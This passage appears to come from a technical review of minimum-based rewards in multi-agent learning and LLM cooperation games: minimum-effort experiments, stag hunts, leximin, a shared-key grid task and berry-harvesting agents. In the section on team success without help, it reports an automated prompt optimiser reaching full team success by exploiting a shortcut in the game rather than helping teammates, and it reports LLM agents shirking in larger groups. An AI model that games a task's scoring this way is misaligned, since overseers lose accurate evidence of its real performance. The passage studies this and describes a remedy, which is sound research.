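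In random groups of four, the size of the foraging groups, high effort would need a starting share of about 79%, because all three companions have to choose it. In clonal groups it would need no minimum share, because all the copies choose the same effort. High-effort clones earn 2 each and low-effort clones earn 1. This is another advantage of clonal groups when effort is subtracted from the reward.

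### What restores high effort

The most direct remedy is to reduce the penalty for effort. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium (2023)* describes an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which two players chose efforts from 110 to 170. Each received the lower of the two efforts minus a fraction of their own. When the fraction was 0.1, they coordinated well on 170. When it was 0.9, they chose 110 about half the time. The ratio b/a predicts this difference, because a player needs to be only 10% sure that the other will match a higher effort when the fraction is 0.1, but 90% sure when it is 0.9. A list of equilibria would not have predicted it, since every common effort is an equilibrium in both versions.

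*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) surveyed the experiments of the following years and found many other ways to raise effort. Groups did better when high effort paid more, when they had more rounds to experiment, and when players could announce their plans. In one study, charging players a fee to take part eliminated coordination failure, presumably because nobody would pay the fee and then choose an effort too low to earn it back. Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it.

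Riedl and colleagues were less optimistic about large groups. In their literature review, they found almost no groups of more than seven that stayed at the best outcome. Even when groups grew slowly, by adding players to a pair that already cooperated, effort was usually above the lowest level but below the highest.

Their own remedy was to let players choose their partners. Groups of eight played 30 rounds with van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs. In one version, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the other, two players interacted only if both agreed to, and a player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among those partners. The payoff also shrank in proportion to the number of people left out.

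Average effort was 4.00 in fixed groups and 6.85 in groups that could choose partners. In nine of the ten groups with partner choice, the minimum reached 7 within the first ten rounds. Players excluded a partner who had made the lowest effort in their circle 39% of the time, but almost never excluded one who had matched or exceeded their own effort. Most of the excluded low-effort players returned with higher effort. Partner choice also led to full effort in groups of 24, the largest in the study, while no fixed group of that size coordinated efficiently.

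This remedy may not suit a designer who wants to help the weakest member. It works because the lowest-scoring players can do better and have a reason to. An agent that scores low because it is slow, or because it started far from the food, cannot respond to exclusion by trying harder. The others would then raise the minimum among themselves by excluding the agent that the minimum reward was meant to protect.

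### Learning programs and language models

People in these experiments could read the payoff table and work out what another choice would have earned, but a simple reinforcement learner gets feedback only on the choice it made. If it chooses effort 7 and the group minimum is 2, it receives $0.30, and it gets no feedback showing that effort 2 would have paid $0.80 until it tries effort 2.

Crawford compared the students' behaviour with a model that learns in this way, becoming more likely to repeat choices that paid well. The model adjusted about ten times more slowly than the students did. A modified version, in which every player learns from the most successful choice in the group, matched the students' behaviour much more closely. Both versions are models of human behaviour, but they suggest that independent learners could spend a long time at wasteful effort levels before they settle.

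Language models start the game with knowledge from their training, and they do much better than people. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models. Ten players, all running on the same model, chose efforts from 0 to 10 in each of five rounds, and each received twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. In 64% of cases, effort was within 20% of the best possible outcome. Kumar and colleagues report that people in such games usually end up at an average effort of about 3 or 4.

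The prompt may partly explain this, because it included a sentence saying that the best outcome for everyone was for all players to choose 10. An alternative prompt left out that sentence but still described the challenge as coordinating on a high effort. Across all six games in the study, the choice of prompt made almost no difference. Another likely reason is that ten copies of one model tend to choose alike, which removes much of the uncertainty that keeps groups of people from coordinating on a high effort.

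High effort also does not always mean that a model understands the game. Some of the smallest models chose an effort of almost exactly 10, but they also took nearly the maximum from a shared pool in another game, where the group did best if nobody took anything. Kumar and colleagues concluded that these models went to extremes whatever the rules. Several larger models chose efforts between 6.1 and 9.5 and took much less from the pool.

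*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models (2025)* reports a similar advantage over people and attributes it to the models' steadiness. However, most of the models failed to coordinate in a game where the best plan was to alternate between two options. A habit of choosing the same high number works well in the minimum-effort game, but it is not a general ability to coordinate.

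Kumar and colleagues also had the models work in teams to analyse data and write scientific reports. Models that made more effort in the game wrote slightly more accurate reports, after adjustment for model size and general ability, but their reports were less complete and scored lower for quality.

### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

The minimum reward can also create a coordination problem where there was a conflict of interest before. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited. A designer can pay both players the lower of their two payoffs, or the total:

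| Choices | Own payoffs | Minimum, paid to both | Total, paid to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One defects | 4 and 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

As with the payoffs used earlier, a player paid the total score does better by cooperating whatever the other player does, while a player paid the minimum score does better by doing the same as the other player. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria when players are paid the minimum, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

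Economists call a game of this kind a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation (2026)* uses a standard version as a test. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt the stag together and 2 each if they both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3.

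Hunting hare is the safer choice there. Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal, its average payoff is 2.5, compared with 2 for hunting the stag. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if its action does better against such a partner. According to Garrido-Merchán, a known problem in multi-agent learning is that independent learners with some randomness in their choices tend to end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when another equilibrium has a higher payoff for everyone.

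The converted prisoner's dilemma is more favourable to cooperation. Against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating gives an average payoff of 2 and defecting gives 1.5. Cooperating has the higher average in any two-player prisoner's dilemma converted this way, because both players receive the victim's payoff whenever they choose differently, and mutual cooperation always gives more than mutual defection. The minimum reward therefore makes mutual cooperation the risk-dominant equilibrium as well as the one with the higher payoff.

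The minimum can be a better shared reward than the total. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 10 instead of 4, the total is 11 when one player defects and 6 when both cooperate, so rewarding the total leads one player to let the other exploit it. Mutual cooperation is still the best outcome under the minimum.

A designer may want to keep part of the individual reward, for example to ease credit assignment. Let the altruism weight w be the share of the minimum in a player's objective, and 1 − w the share of its own payoff. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 itself, while the minimum is 1, so defecting is worth

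4 × (1 − w) + 1 × w = 4 − 3w

Once the weight w reaches one third, defecting against a cooperator yields no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is stable. Mutual defection is stable at every weight, because against a defector, cooperating always yields 1 and defecting always yields 2.

When w is one third, however, cooperating is the better choice only if the other player is certain to cooperate. More generally, the other player must cooperate with probability greater than 1/(3w), which is two thirds when w is one half. An untrained partner that acts at random cooperates about half the time, so w must be above two thirds for cooperating to be the better choice at the start of training.

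If the reward mixes in the mean instead of the minimum, cooperation is not stable until the weight on the mean reaches two thirds. Above that weight, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The minimum therefore needs a smaller weight to sustain cooperation when the players already expect it, but the mean is more reliable when they expect defection.

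A single policy that chooses for both players avoids the problem because it can compare the joint moves and pick the one that gives a reward of 3. Garrido-Merchán warns that a game with a common reward is an ordinary single-agent problem only for such a central planner. Separate learners also have to settle on the same solution, which may be another reason the foraging agents did better under centralised control.

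### Effort above the minimum

Even when a group has settled on a good equilibrium, rewarding everyone by the lowest score gives most agents very little feedback on their own actions. If four agents score 10, 8, 6 and 2, only the weakest can raise the reward by collecting more. An extra unit collected by that agent raises the reward by one, whereas under mean reward an extra unit collected by any of the four raises it by a quarter. Summed over the four agents, the signal is equally strong under both rewards, but under the minimum the weakest agent receives all of it.

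The other three agents' reward does not show whether they are getting better or worse. Together they could lose 18 units before the minimum changed. If their policies drift during training, they may lose the ability to gather food, and nothing corrects this until one of them becomes the weakest.

In the minimum-effort game, any effort above the group's minimum is lost because players cannot transfer effort to one another. Foraging agents can put their surplus to use by giving food away. But the algorithm has to learn gathering and giving together, because gathering more than the weakest agent earns no reward unless a gift follows, and an agent cannot give away food it has not gathered. An agent will probably have to make a few successful gifts by chance before its algorithm assigns value to gathering the extra food.

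### Ties and the lexicographic rule

When two agents tie for last place, a gift to only one of them doesn't raise the minimum. Suppose the scores are 2, 2, 6 and 8, and the third agent gives one unit to the first. The scores become 3, 2, 5 and 8, and the minimum is still 2. It rises to 3 only if the second agent also receives a unit. If an agent exploring at random has an independent 10% chance of helping each of the two during a run, it will help both in only 1% of runs. With three agents tied for last place, it will help all three in only 0.1% of runs.

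Ties for the lowest score are common, because agents that all start with nothing start out tied. A group of four can collect 40 units of food and still have a minimum of 0 if one agent has found none. A bonus for raising the minimum also gives no reward for a gift to only one of two agents tied for last place.

In the version of van Huyck and colleagues' experiment where effort was free, a group could be in equilibrium even at effort 1, because when two or more players tie for the lowest effort, none of them can raise the minimum alone. The students still chose 7, because they could see from the payoffs that a higher effort could never hurt them and might help. A program that learns only from its reward would have no reason to switch from 1 to 7 in such a tie, since its reward would be the same.

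The usual repair is a lexicographic rule, often called leximin. It compares the lowest scores of two outcomes, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. From lowest to highest, the scores are 2, 2, 6 and 8 before the gift and 2, 3, 5 and 8 after it. The lowest scores are equal and the second lowest has risen, so the gift counts as an improvement. The rule also gives the agents above the minimum a reason to collect more, since 2, 2, 7 and 8 ranks above 2, 2, 6 and 8.

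The difficulty is that the rule produces a ranking, while most learning algorithms need a number. If scores are whole numbers with a known limit, a designer can convert one into the other. On the smaller foraging grid, which holds at most 60 units of food, the reward could be

61³ × lowest + 61² × second lowest + 61 × third lowest + highest

This gives the right order in every case, but a unit for the weakest agent counts 226,981 times as much as a unit for the strongest. Small random changes in the lowest score would drown out the training signal from the other scores. The alternative is to train in stages, first raising the lowest score as far as possible, then raising the second lowest without letting the lowest fall, and so on. With four agents, this takes up to four rounds of training.

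The lexicographic rule also leaves the coordination problem unsolved. In the prisoner's dilemma, it ranks mutual defection, with payoffs of 2 and 2, above an outcome with payoffs of 1 and 4, so a player whose partner defects still does better by defecting.

A harmonic mean handles ties more simply. In the example above, it rises from 3.10 to 3.45 after the first gift, without enormous weights or separate stages. However, it sometimes ranks an outcome higher even though the weakest agent does worse. The harmonic mean of 2, 9, 9 and 9 is 4.8, so it ranks that outcome above 3, 3, 3 and 3, while the minimum and the lexicographic rule both rank it below.

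## Tasks that pay the group only if every agent succeeds

In some tasks, each agent scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. A minimum reward, which equals the lowest score in the group, is then 1 if every agent succeeds and 0 if any agent fails. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called tasks that depend on every member "conjunctive". *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), which applies Steiner's classification to teams of language models, warns that such tasks often lead to free riding or coordination bottlenecks.

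Two recent studies combined an all-or-nothing group reward with an individual one, so an agent could still earn something if the group failed. In a grid world with two doors and one key, agents lost nothing by helping, but most algorithms never learned to help. In a text game for language models, the leading models interpreted the payoffs correctly, but they had to give up an individual reward to help.

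### One key for two doors

Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, placed two agents in a grid of four by four squares with a locked door for each agent and a single key. They named the task after Manitokan, a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use. The agents, the doors and the key start each episode in random positions, and each agent sees only the nine squares around its own position. An agent can move forward, turn, pick up the key, drop it or open its door. An episode lasts at most 150 steps, and a successful one goes as follows:

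1. One agent finds the key, opens its door and receives 0.5.
2. It drops the key.
3. The other agent finds the key, opens its own door and receives 0.5.
4. Both agents receive a further 1.

If x is 1 for an agent whose door is open and 0 otherwise, agent i's reward over the episode is

0.5 × xᵢ + 1 × min(x₁, x₂)

The minimum therefore accounts for two thirds of what each agent can earn.

An agent that has opened its door no longer needs the key, so it loses nothing by dropping it. In the foraging experiments, by contrast, an agent that gave food away had less left for itself. An agent that drops the key too early, however, may never open its own door.

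Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent dropped it or it was there from the start. When the agents receive the collective reward, nothing the finder has observed links that reward to the other agent's help, so it has no basis for helping in return.

The giver's algorithm also has trouble assigning credit. It has to connect dropping the key with a reward that arrives many steps later, and only if the other agent finds both the key and its door. Early in training the other agent seldom does both, so most drops lead to no reward. The giver may therefore learn to keep the key before the other agent has learned to use it.

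### Worse than random

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, running ten simulations of each for 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel copies of the grid. With all nine, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. The random agents rarely succeeded either, since the chart's scale goes up to only about 6%.

The algorithms failed in different ways. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN combine the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the whole group. Under these four, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether and earned little from their own doors. Under MAPPO and SAF, the agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key afterwards.

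Malenfant and Richards suggest that when agents share updates, noise from the unrewarded agent can swamp the signal from the rewarded one. But even in a version with one agent, one key and one door, a deep Q-learning agent never got above 50% success, while the agents that adjusted their policies directly did better. The four algorithms that combine value estimates all build on Q-learning, so some of their difficulty may come from rare rewards in general, not only from hidden gifts.

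### What made learning succeed

Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Adding each agent's own last action to its observations helped, but only for agents trained with a plain policy gradient, which makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected. These agents then opened both doors far more often than random agents did (the chart of these results has a scale that goes up to 50%). COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed with the same information.

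Malenfant and Richards's explanation, that the agents could not see themselves drop the key, is incomplete. All the agents had a memory, so an agent that could see whether it held the key could already have worked out that it had dropped it. The order of actions seems to matter, since agents given their last eight actions in shuffled order almost never succeeded. Giving agents only their last action was enough, and longer histories brought no clear improvement.

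Success still varied widely, which Malenfant and Richards attributed to the collective reward's dependence on the other agent's changing policy. They separated the expected collective reward, J_c, from the individual one and added a correction term to the learning rule:

update for agent i = usual policy gradient + ∇ᵢ∇ⱼJ_c × Ψ

The symbols ∇ᵢ and ∇ⱼ stand for the rates at which J_c changes as agents i and j adjust their policies. The scaling factor Ψ is 1 divided by the average logarithm of the probabilities that the other agent's policy assigns to its final actions. In a variant called self-correction, an agent uses its own policy in place of the other's, so it doesn't need access to the other agent's program. Malenfant and Richards justify this by pointing out that both agents have the same best policy.

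Over 26,000 episodes, agents with and without self-correction reached fairly high success rates (the chart's scale goes up to 60%), but those with it had the steadiest results. The last action therefore made success possible, and the correction made it more reliable. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the correction's sign, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it. These experiments are better evidence for the method than the derivation, which equates the average log-probability with the policy's entropy even though the two have opposite signs.

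The researchers also removed one part of the reward at a time. With only the individual reward, the agents never learned to share the key. With only the collective reward, which is a pure minimum reward, they sometimes opened both doors, but much less often than with both rewards. An individual reward can therefore help a group reach a goal that depends on its last member, probably because it first teaches each agent to use the key. A minimum over graded scores, such as units of food, would be less severe because it increases with any improvement by the weakest agent, whereas the collective reward is zero until the last door opens.

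Agents also learned faster when they received an extra reward for dropping the key after opening their door. But agents penalized for every step they held the key seemed to avoid it altogether.

### Paying to warn a teammate

In the key task, an agent loses nothing by helping. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a game in which an agent gives something up to help. Economists speak of moral hazard when effort is a burden to the person making it and others cannot observe it well. In a team that shares what it produces, each member bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit, so members tend to do too little. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982.

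Each agent in the game is a language model that chooses from a list of options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and the agent should choose the most valuable safe one. In one example, the options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the first is unsafe, so the agent should choose the second. An agent cannot look up its own unsafe option, but it can pay to look up another agent's and then post an anonymous warning.

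Before making its final choice, each agent either answers an easy question or makes a query, which reveals the next agent's unsafe option. A correct answer to the easy question earns 0.35. A query subtracts 0.10 and means giving up the easy question, so it leaves the agent 0.45 worse off than a correct answer would. An agent receives 0.15 if its own final choice is right, and another 0.50 if everyone's final choice is right.

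If agents pass on and use every warning, and never find the right option without one, each of two agents receives:

| Own choice | Partner queries | Partner answers the easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answer the easy question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. An agent benefits from querying only if its partner is more than 90% likely to query too, because the 0.45 it gives up by querying is 90% of the 0.50 it gains if both query. The corresponding threshold for a pair in van Huyck and colleagues' minimum-effort game was only 50%. With ten agents in the querying task, the other nine must all query, so each must be more than about 98.8% likely to do so if they choose independently.

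### Where helping stops paying

To separate the models' response to incentives from their guesses about a partner, Malenfant had each model play with a scripted partner that always did its part. If the model queried, the team succeeded, and if it answered the easy question, the team failed. Team success was worth 1 to the pair, and Malenfant varied the model's share of it, α, along with the query cost, k. A model that cares only about its own payoff should query when

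α > 0.35 + k

With a penalty of 0.10, a model breaks even on querying when its share is 0.45. If its share is 0.40, it loses 0.05 by querying, even though the pair gains 1 and the penalties total only 0.45.

Each of five models made 3,015 decisions over 67 combinations of share and cost. The share at which GPT-5.6 Sol switched to querying differed from the predicted boundary by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra never queried below the boundary, but Claude Opus 4.8 often queried when its share was much lower. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 queried more than half the time in every combination.

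Every model answered at least 99.7% of the questions about the payoffs correctly, so bad arithmetic does not explain these differences. Fable 5 often acknowledged that querying would lower its own payoff and did it anyway. In one case it wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." This looks like acting for the group beyond what the agent was rewarded for, but the prompt may have encouraged such answers by asking for a short reason that included "a safety-or-format check", and a stated reason need not be the real cause of a choice.

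The models that made the most sacrifices for a scripted partner were not the ones that helped most in the full game, where both agents ran on the same model:

| Model | Queried a scripted partner's case at a loss to itself | Queried in the full game | Team success in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 90.0% | 77.8% |
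| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 26.7% | 0% |

Formatting errors explain part of this. In the full game, fewer than half of the agents running on Muse or Fable gave valid answers at every stage. But Fable also chose the easy question about 71% of the time, so it was less willing to help a real partner than a reliable one. Only three of the fourteen open-weight models in the study beat the 11.7% success rate of agents that chose valid actions at random.

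In the full game, Sol often queried even when answering the easy question would have earned it more. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the query cost is between 0.15 and 0.30. At a cost of 0.20, for example, both agents get 0.45 if both query, but either could get 0.50 by answering the easy question instead. Sol still queried 77.8% of the time at that cost, and its rate dropped to 4.4% only at 0.40. It may have been cooperating at its own expense, or it may have expected a copy of itself to make the same choice, in which case querying gives the higher payoff at costs up to 0.30.

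### Team success without help

Rewarding agents for team success does not guarantee that they learn to help one another. In the main version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so an agent that learned this could choose the second-highest option every time and never need a warning.

Malenfant used GEPA, an automated method, to rewrite the models' instructions and raise their scores. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. All three rewritten prompts used the shortcut. Team success under these prompts fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of visible value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one.

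Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, tests each prompt on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no shortcut works for all of them. It also credits a query only if the result is better than it would have been without one. With these prompts, Muse queried every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

### Shirking and compounding error in larger teams

Malenfant also ran the game with up to ten agents, in 45 episodes for each group size. If each agent makes the right final choice with probability p, independently of the others, the group succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a group of ten to succeed half the time, p has to be about 93%. If individual accuracy stays the same as the group grows and group success falls in line with pⁿ, the decline comes from compounding error rather than shirking.

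| Model | Queries, 2 agents → 10 | Individual accuracy, 2 agents → 10 | Team success, 2 agents → 10 | p¹⁰ at the ten-agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 96.0% | 100% → 96.0% | 100% → 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 36.7% → 43.8% | 35.6% → 43.8% | 15.6% → 0% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% → 14.7% | 88.9% → 14.7% | 77.8% → 0% | less than 0.001% |

Nemotron's individual accuracy stayed between about 36% and 50% at every group size. Team success was 13.3% with three agents and at most 2.2% (one episode in 45) in larger groups. At an accuracy of 43.8%, ten agents would all be right about once in 3,800 episodes, so 45 failures in a row are unsurprising.

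The fall in Nemotron's team success therefore results from compounding error. Shirking may still help explain why its accuracy was low to begin with. Between 15% and 24% of its agents answered the easy question correctly instead of querying, and each left a teammate without a warning. Many others gave answers in an invalid format.

The agents running on Opus, by contrast, did shirk more as the group grew. If their accuracy had stayed at 88.9%, groups of six would have succeeded about 49% of the time and groups of ten about 31%, but no group of six or more succeeded. The agents always answered in a valid format, and they moved steadily from querying to the easy question.

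This change fits the incentives, since each agent has less reason to query when more companions must also query. By that standard, Sol queried too much in groups of ten. Each companion queried 96% of the time, so all nine would query only about 69% of the time, below the 90% that makes a query worthwhile. An agent that queried could therefore expect to lose about 0.10. Muse's groups failed for a different reason, because the share of its agents that gave valid answers throughout fell from 44.4% in groups of two to 12.7% in groups of ten.

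The same arithmetic applies to any minimum reward computed separately for each episode. If ten agents each succeed 96% of the time, the lowest of their scores averages only 66.5%, because a different agent can fail each time. The average minimum of graded scores also usually falls as a group grows, even if the new members are as capable as the old ones. A lower minimum in a larger group therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agents have become less cooperative.

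### How far one weak member limits a team

The idea that the weakest member limits the whole team is sometimes called the short-board effect, after a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest board. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some members really are less capable. Five language-model agents, acting as a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, programmed the video game Snake together. The researchers scored each result by how many of six required features worked.

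In a team running entirely on Qwen Plus, all six features worked. Xu and colleagues then gave one role at a time to a weaker model, Qwen1.5 32b, and ran each version about ten times. A weak engineer caused the project to fail, although the team still produced plenty of code. With a weak architect or manager, fewer features worked, but the project didn't stop. A weak tester also led to fewer working features, but the team produced more code for the same amount of text because the tester sent less work back to the engineer.

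When several members were weak, the team usually did worse than when any one of them was the only weak member. Xu and colleagues found that multiplying the separate effects predicted the results well. For example, if a weak product manager alone cut completion to 80% of the normal level and a weak architect alone cut it to 70%, having both would cut it to 56%. If only the weakest member mattered, the figure would be 70%.

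The evidence for multiplication is limited because the researchers added weak members in a fixed order and built only one program. No team with a weak engineer completed the program, so those teams could not be used to test the rule. The agents also did not learn or receive rewards, so the study is about ability rather than incentives.

Even so, the results suggest a problem with minimum reward in teams whose members do different jobs. If the team's result is the product of how well each member does their job, improving any member helps, and improving the engineer may help more than improving a weaker tester. A minimum reward based on members' separate scores would increase only if the tester improved.

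## Harvesting agents given a bonus for raising the lowest well-being

An agent rewarded only for the lowest score in its group learns little from its own successes unless it is the weakest. Woodgate and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each agent's own reward and adding or subtracting 0.4 depending on how its action affected the lowest well-being. They tested this design, called RAWL·E after Rawls, on agents that gathered berries. Well-being was more equal among RAWL·E agents than among agents without the bonus, and the worst-off agent did better.

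The researchers were interested in norms, or patterns of behaviour that a whole group adopts. Self-interested agents can develop a norm that exploits some of them, and agents that learn by copying one another will spread it. So the researchers gave the agents a principle of fairness instead of having them infer one from what others did.

### Three modules

Each RAWL·E agent learns separately and has three modules. The interaction module chooses actions using a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the same values as the tables in the foraging study. The network's inputs are the agent's own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and the well-being of every agent in the group. The ethics module compares the lowest well-being before and after an action, and the interaction module adds the resulting bonus or penalty to the agent's reward.

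The norms module records the agent's behaviour as rules, such as "if no berries, then move". It scores each rule by multiplying the number of times the agent has used it by the reward it brought, and gives older rules less weight. A rule becomes a norm when 90% of the agents have adopted it, which in a group of four means all of them. In the published algorithm, the norms only describe the agents' behaviour, because the network doesn't use them to choose actions.

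### Unequal abilities and unequal plots

Four agents shared a grid with 12 berries. In one scenario, short agents could gather only berries on the ground, and tall agents only berries in trees. In the other, each agent could harvest only its own plot of a community garden, and some plots grew more berries than others. In both scenarios, agents with health of at least 0.6 could throw berries to one another across the grid. The differences between agents make this a harder test of fairness than the foraging room, where all four agents started in equivalent positions.

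An agent's well-being is the number of steps it could survive on what it has:

well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries carried) / 0.01

Eating a berry adds 0.1 to an agent's health, and health falls by 0.01 each step. A carried berry counts as much toward well-being as an eaten one, so eating leaves well-being unchanged. Throwing a berry moves well-being from one agent to another, and a throw to the worst-off agent usually raises the group's lowest well-being immediately.

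The published settings are inconsistent with the published results. An agent that starts with a health of 5.0 and loses 0.01 per step could survive 500 steps without eating. Episodes ended after 50 steps or when all the agents had died, yet the baseline group's episodes averaged only 38 steps in the scenario with unequal abilities. The comparison between the groups is still informative if both used the same settings, but readers cannot safely convert the well-being figures into numbers of berries.

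### What a throw earns

The baseline agents had the same kind of network but no ethics module. They too received a reward for throwing berries, so they were not purely selfish.

| Event | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throwing a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failed attempt to eat or throw | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Surviving the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
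| Dying | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Raising the lowest well-being | 0 | 0.4 |
| Penalty from the ethics module | 0 | −0.4 |

Woodgate and colleagues reduced the rewards for gathering and eating so that RAWL·E agents would not do better merely because they received more reward. But the reduction also makes eating a berry less attractive relative to throwing it, which can change what an agent chooses. A baseline agent with a berry in its bag earns 1.0 by eating it and 0.5 by throwing it. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.8 by eating it and 0.9 by throwing it to the worst-off agent. If eating still earned 1.0, that throw would earn slightly less immediate reward than eating.

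The smaller penalty for failed throws also means that agents lose less reward when they experiment with throwing. The results therefore reflect all the changes together. To isolate the bonus, the researchers would have needed a third group with the reduced rewards and no ethics module.

Woodgate and colleagues compare the bonus to happiness from helping and the penalty to guilt. A simpler explanation is that feeding the worst-off agent earns more reward.

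### Results

The researchers tested both kinds of group over 2,000 episodes in each scenario.

| Measure | Unequal plots: baseline | Unequal plots: RAWL·E | Unequal abilities: baseline | Unequal abilities: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
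| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Length of episode in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

With unequal plots, the lowest well-being was about 50% higher under RAWL·E than under the baseline, and total well-being was 16% higher. (One sentence in the paper gives the baseline's total well-being as 20.60, but that is RAWL·E's figure for berries eaten.) Neither the total number of berries eaten nor the fewest eaten by any agent differed significantly in either scenario.

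The difference may not have been significant because of how the researchers counted berries. The figures look like averages of a running count over the steps of an episode. A count that climbs steadily from 0 to 38 has an average of 19 and a standard deviation of about 11, close to the baseline's 18.94 and 11.35. If so, the groups with unequal plots ate about 38 and 41 berries by the end, and most of the variation in the test came from the count rising during each episode. A test on the final counts could have detected a much smaller difference.

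Woodgate and colleagues do not report the best-off agent's well-being, but their other figures give a range for it. If the averages for unequal plots are treated as describing a single group of four, the highest well-being must have been between about 18 and 21 in the baseline and between about 18 and 19 under RAWL·E. It therefore fell by at most about 3 units and may not have fallen at all. Only results for each plot would show whether the agent with the richest plot was worse off.

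### The norms that emerged

RAWL·E agents learned norms of throwing berries, such as this one:

if health is high, berries are medium and a neighbour's well-being is low, then throw

Baseline agents were also rewarded for throwing and learned to do it, but their norms covered narrower circumstances. With unequal plots, throwing norms were used an average of 42 times under RAWL·E and 26 times in the baseline. With unequal abilities, the averages were 27 and 15. Woodgate and colleagues also report higher fitness for RAWL·E's throwing norms, but this is weaker evidence because fitness includes the reward, and RAWL·E agents receive an extra 0.4 for a successful throw.

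One of the norms under unequal abilities was to throw when health is high, regardless of anyone else's well-being. An agent following it would earn 0.5 for a throw to any recipient, so some of the generosity may come from the ordinary reward for throwing, which the lower reward for eating makes more attractive.

### A follow-up with other principles

RAWL·E's baseline does not show whether a bonus for raising the minimum well-being works better than one for raising the total. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) compared several such bonuses in another berry harvest. Each agent could collect berries of only one colour, and some colours were more plentiful. Egoistic agents received no bonus. Utilitarian agents received one for raising the total, maximin agents for raising the minimum, and egalitarian agents for reducing the sum of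 everyone's distances from the average. A combined version, PriENE, averaged the signals from the different principles.

| Agents | Gini index | Fewest berries | Most berries | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 0.43 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 69.12 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 77.14 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 79.51 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 65.82 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 78.64 |

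The maximin agents collected the most food as a group, but their weakest member had hardly more than the weakest egoist. The egalitarian bonus helped the weakest member much more, but reduced the strongest member's share and the total. These results are preliminary, and Woodgate and Ajmeri give only averages, so small differences such as 2.09 against 2.06 may be due to chance.

Ties for last place may explain part of the gap, since a maximin agent earns no bonus for helping only one of the tied agents, while an egalitarian agent can. If agents have 2, 2, 6 and 8 berries and the third gives one to the first, the sum of their distances from the average falls from 10 to 8. But an egalitarian agent would also earn a bonus if the strongest agent instead lost a berry and no one gained it, because the sum would fall to 9. This may be why the egalitarian groups had the lowest total.

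### Penalising harm or inaction

Woodgate and colleagues describe the penalty in two ways. In their equation and algorithm, an agent loses 0.4 if the lowest well-being falls and nothing if it stays the same. In their description of the experiment, an agent loses 0.4 if it could have raised the lowest well-being but did something else.

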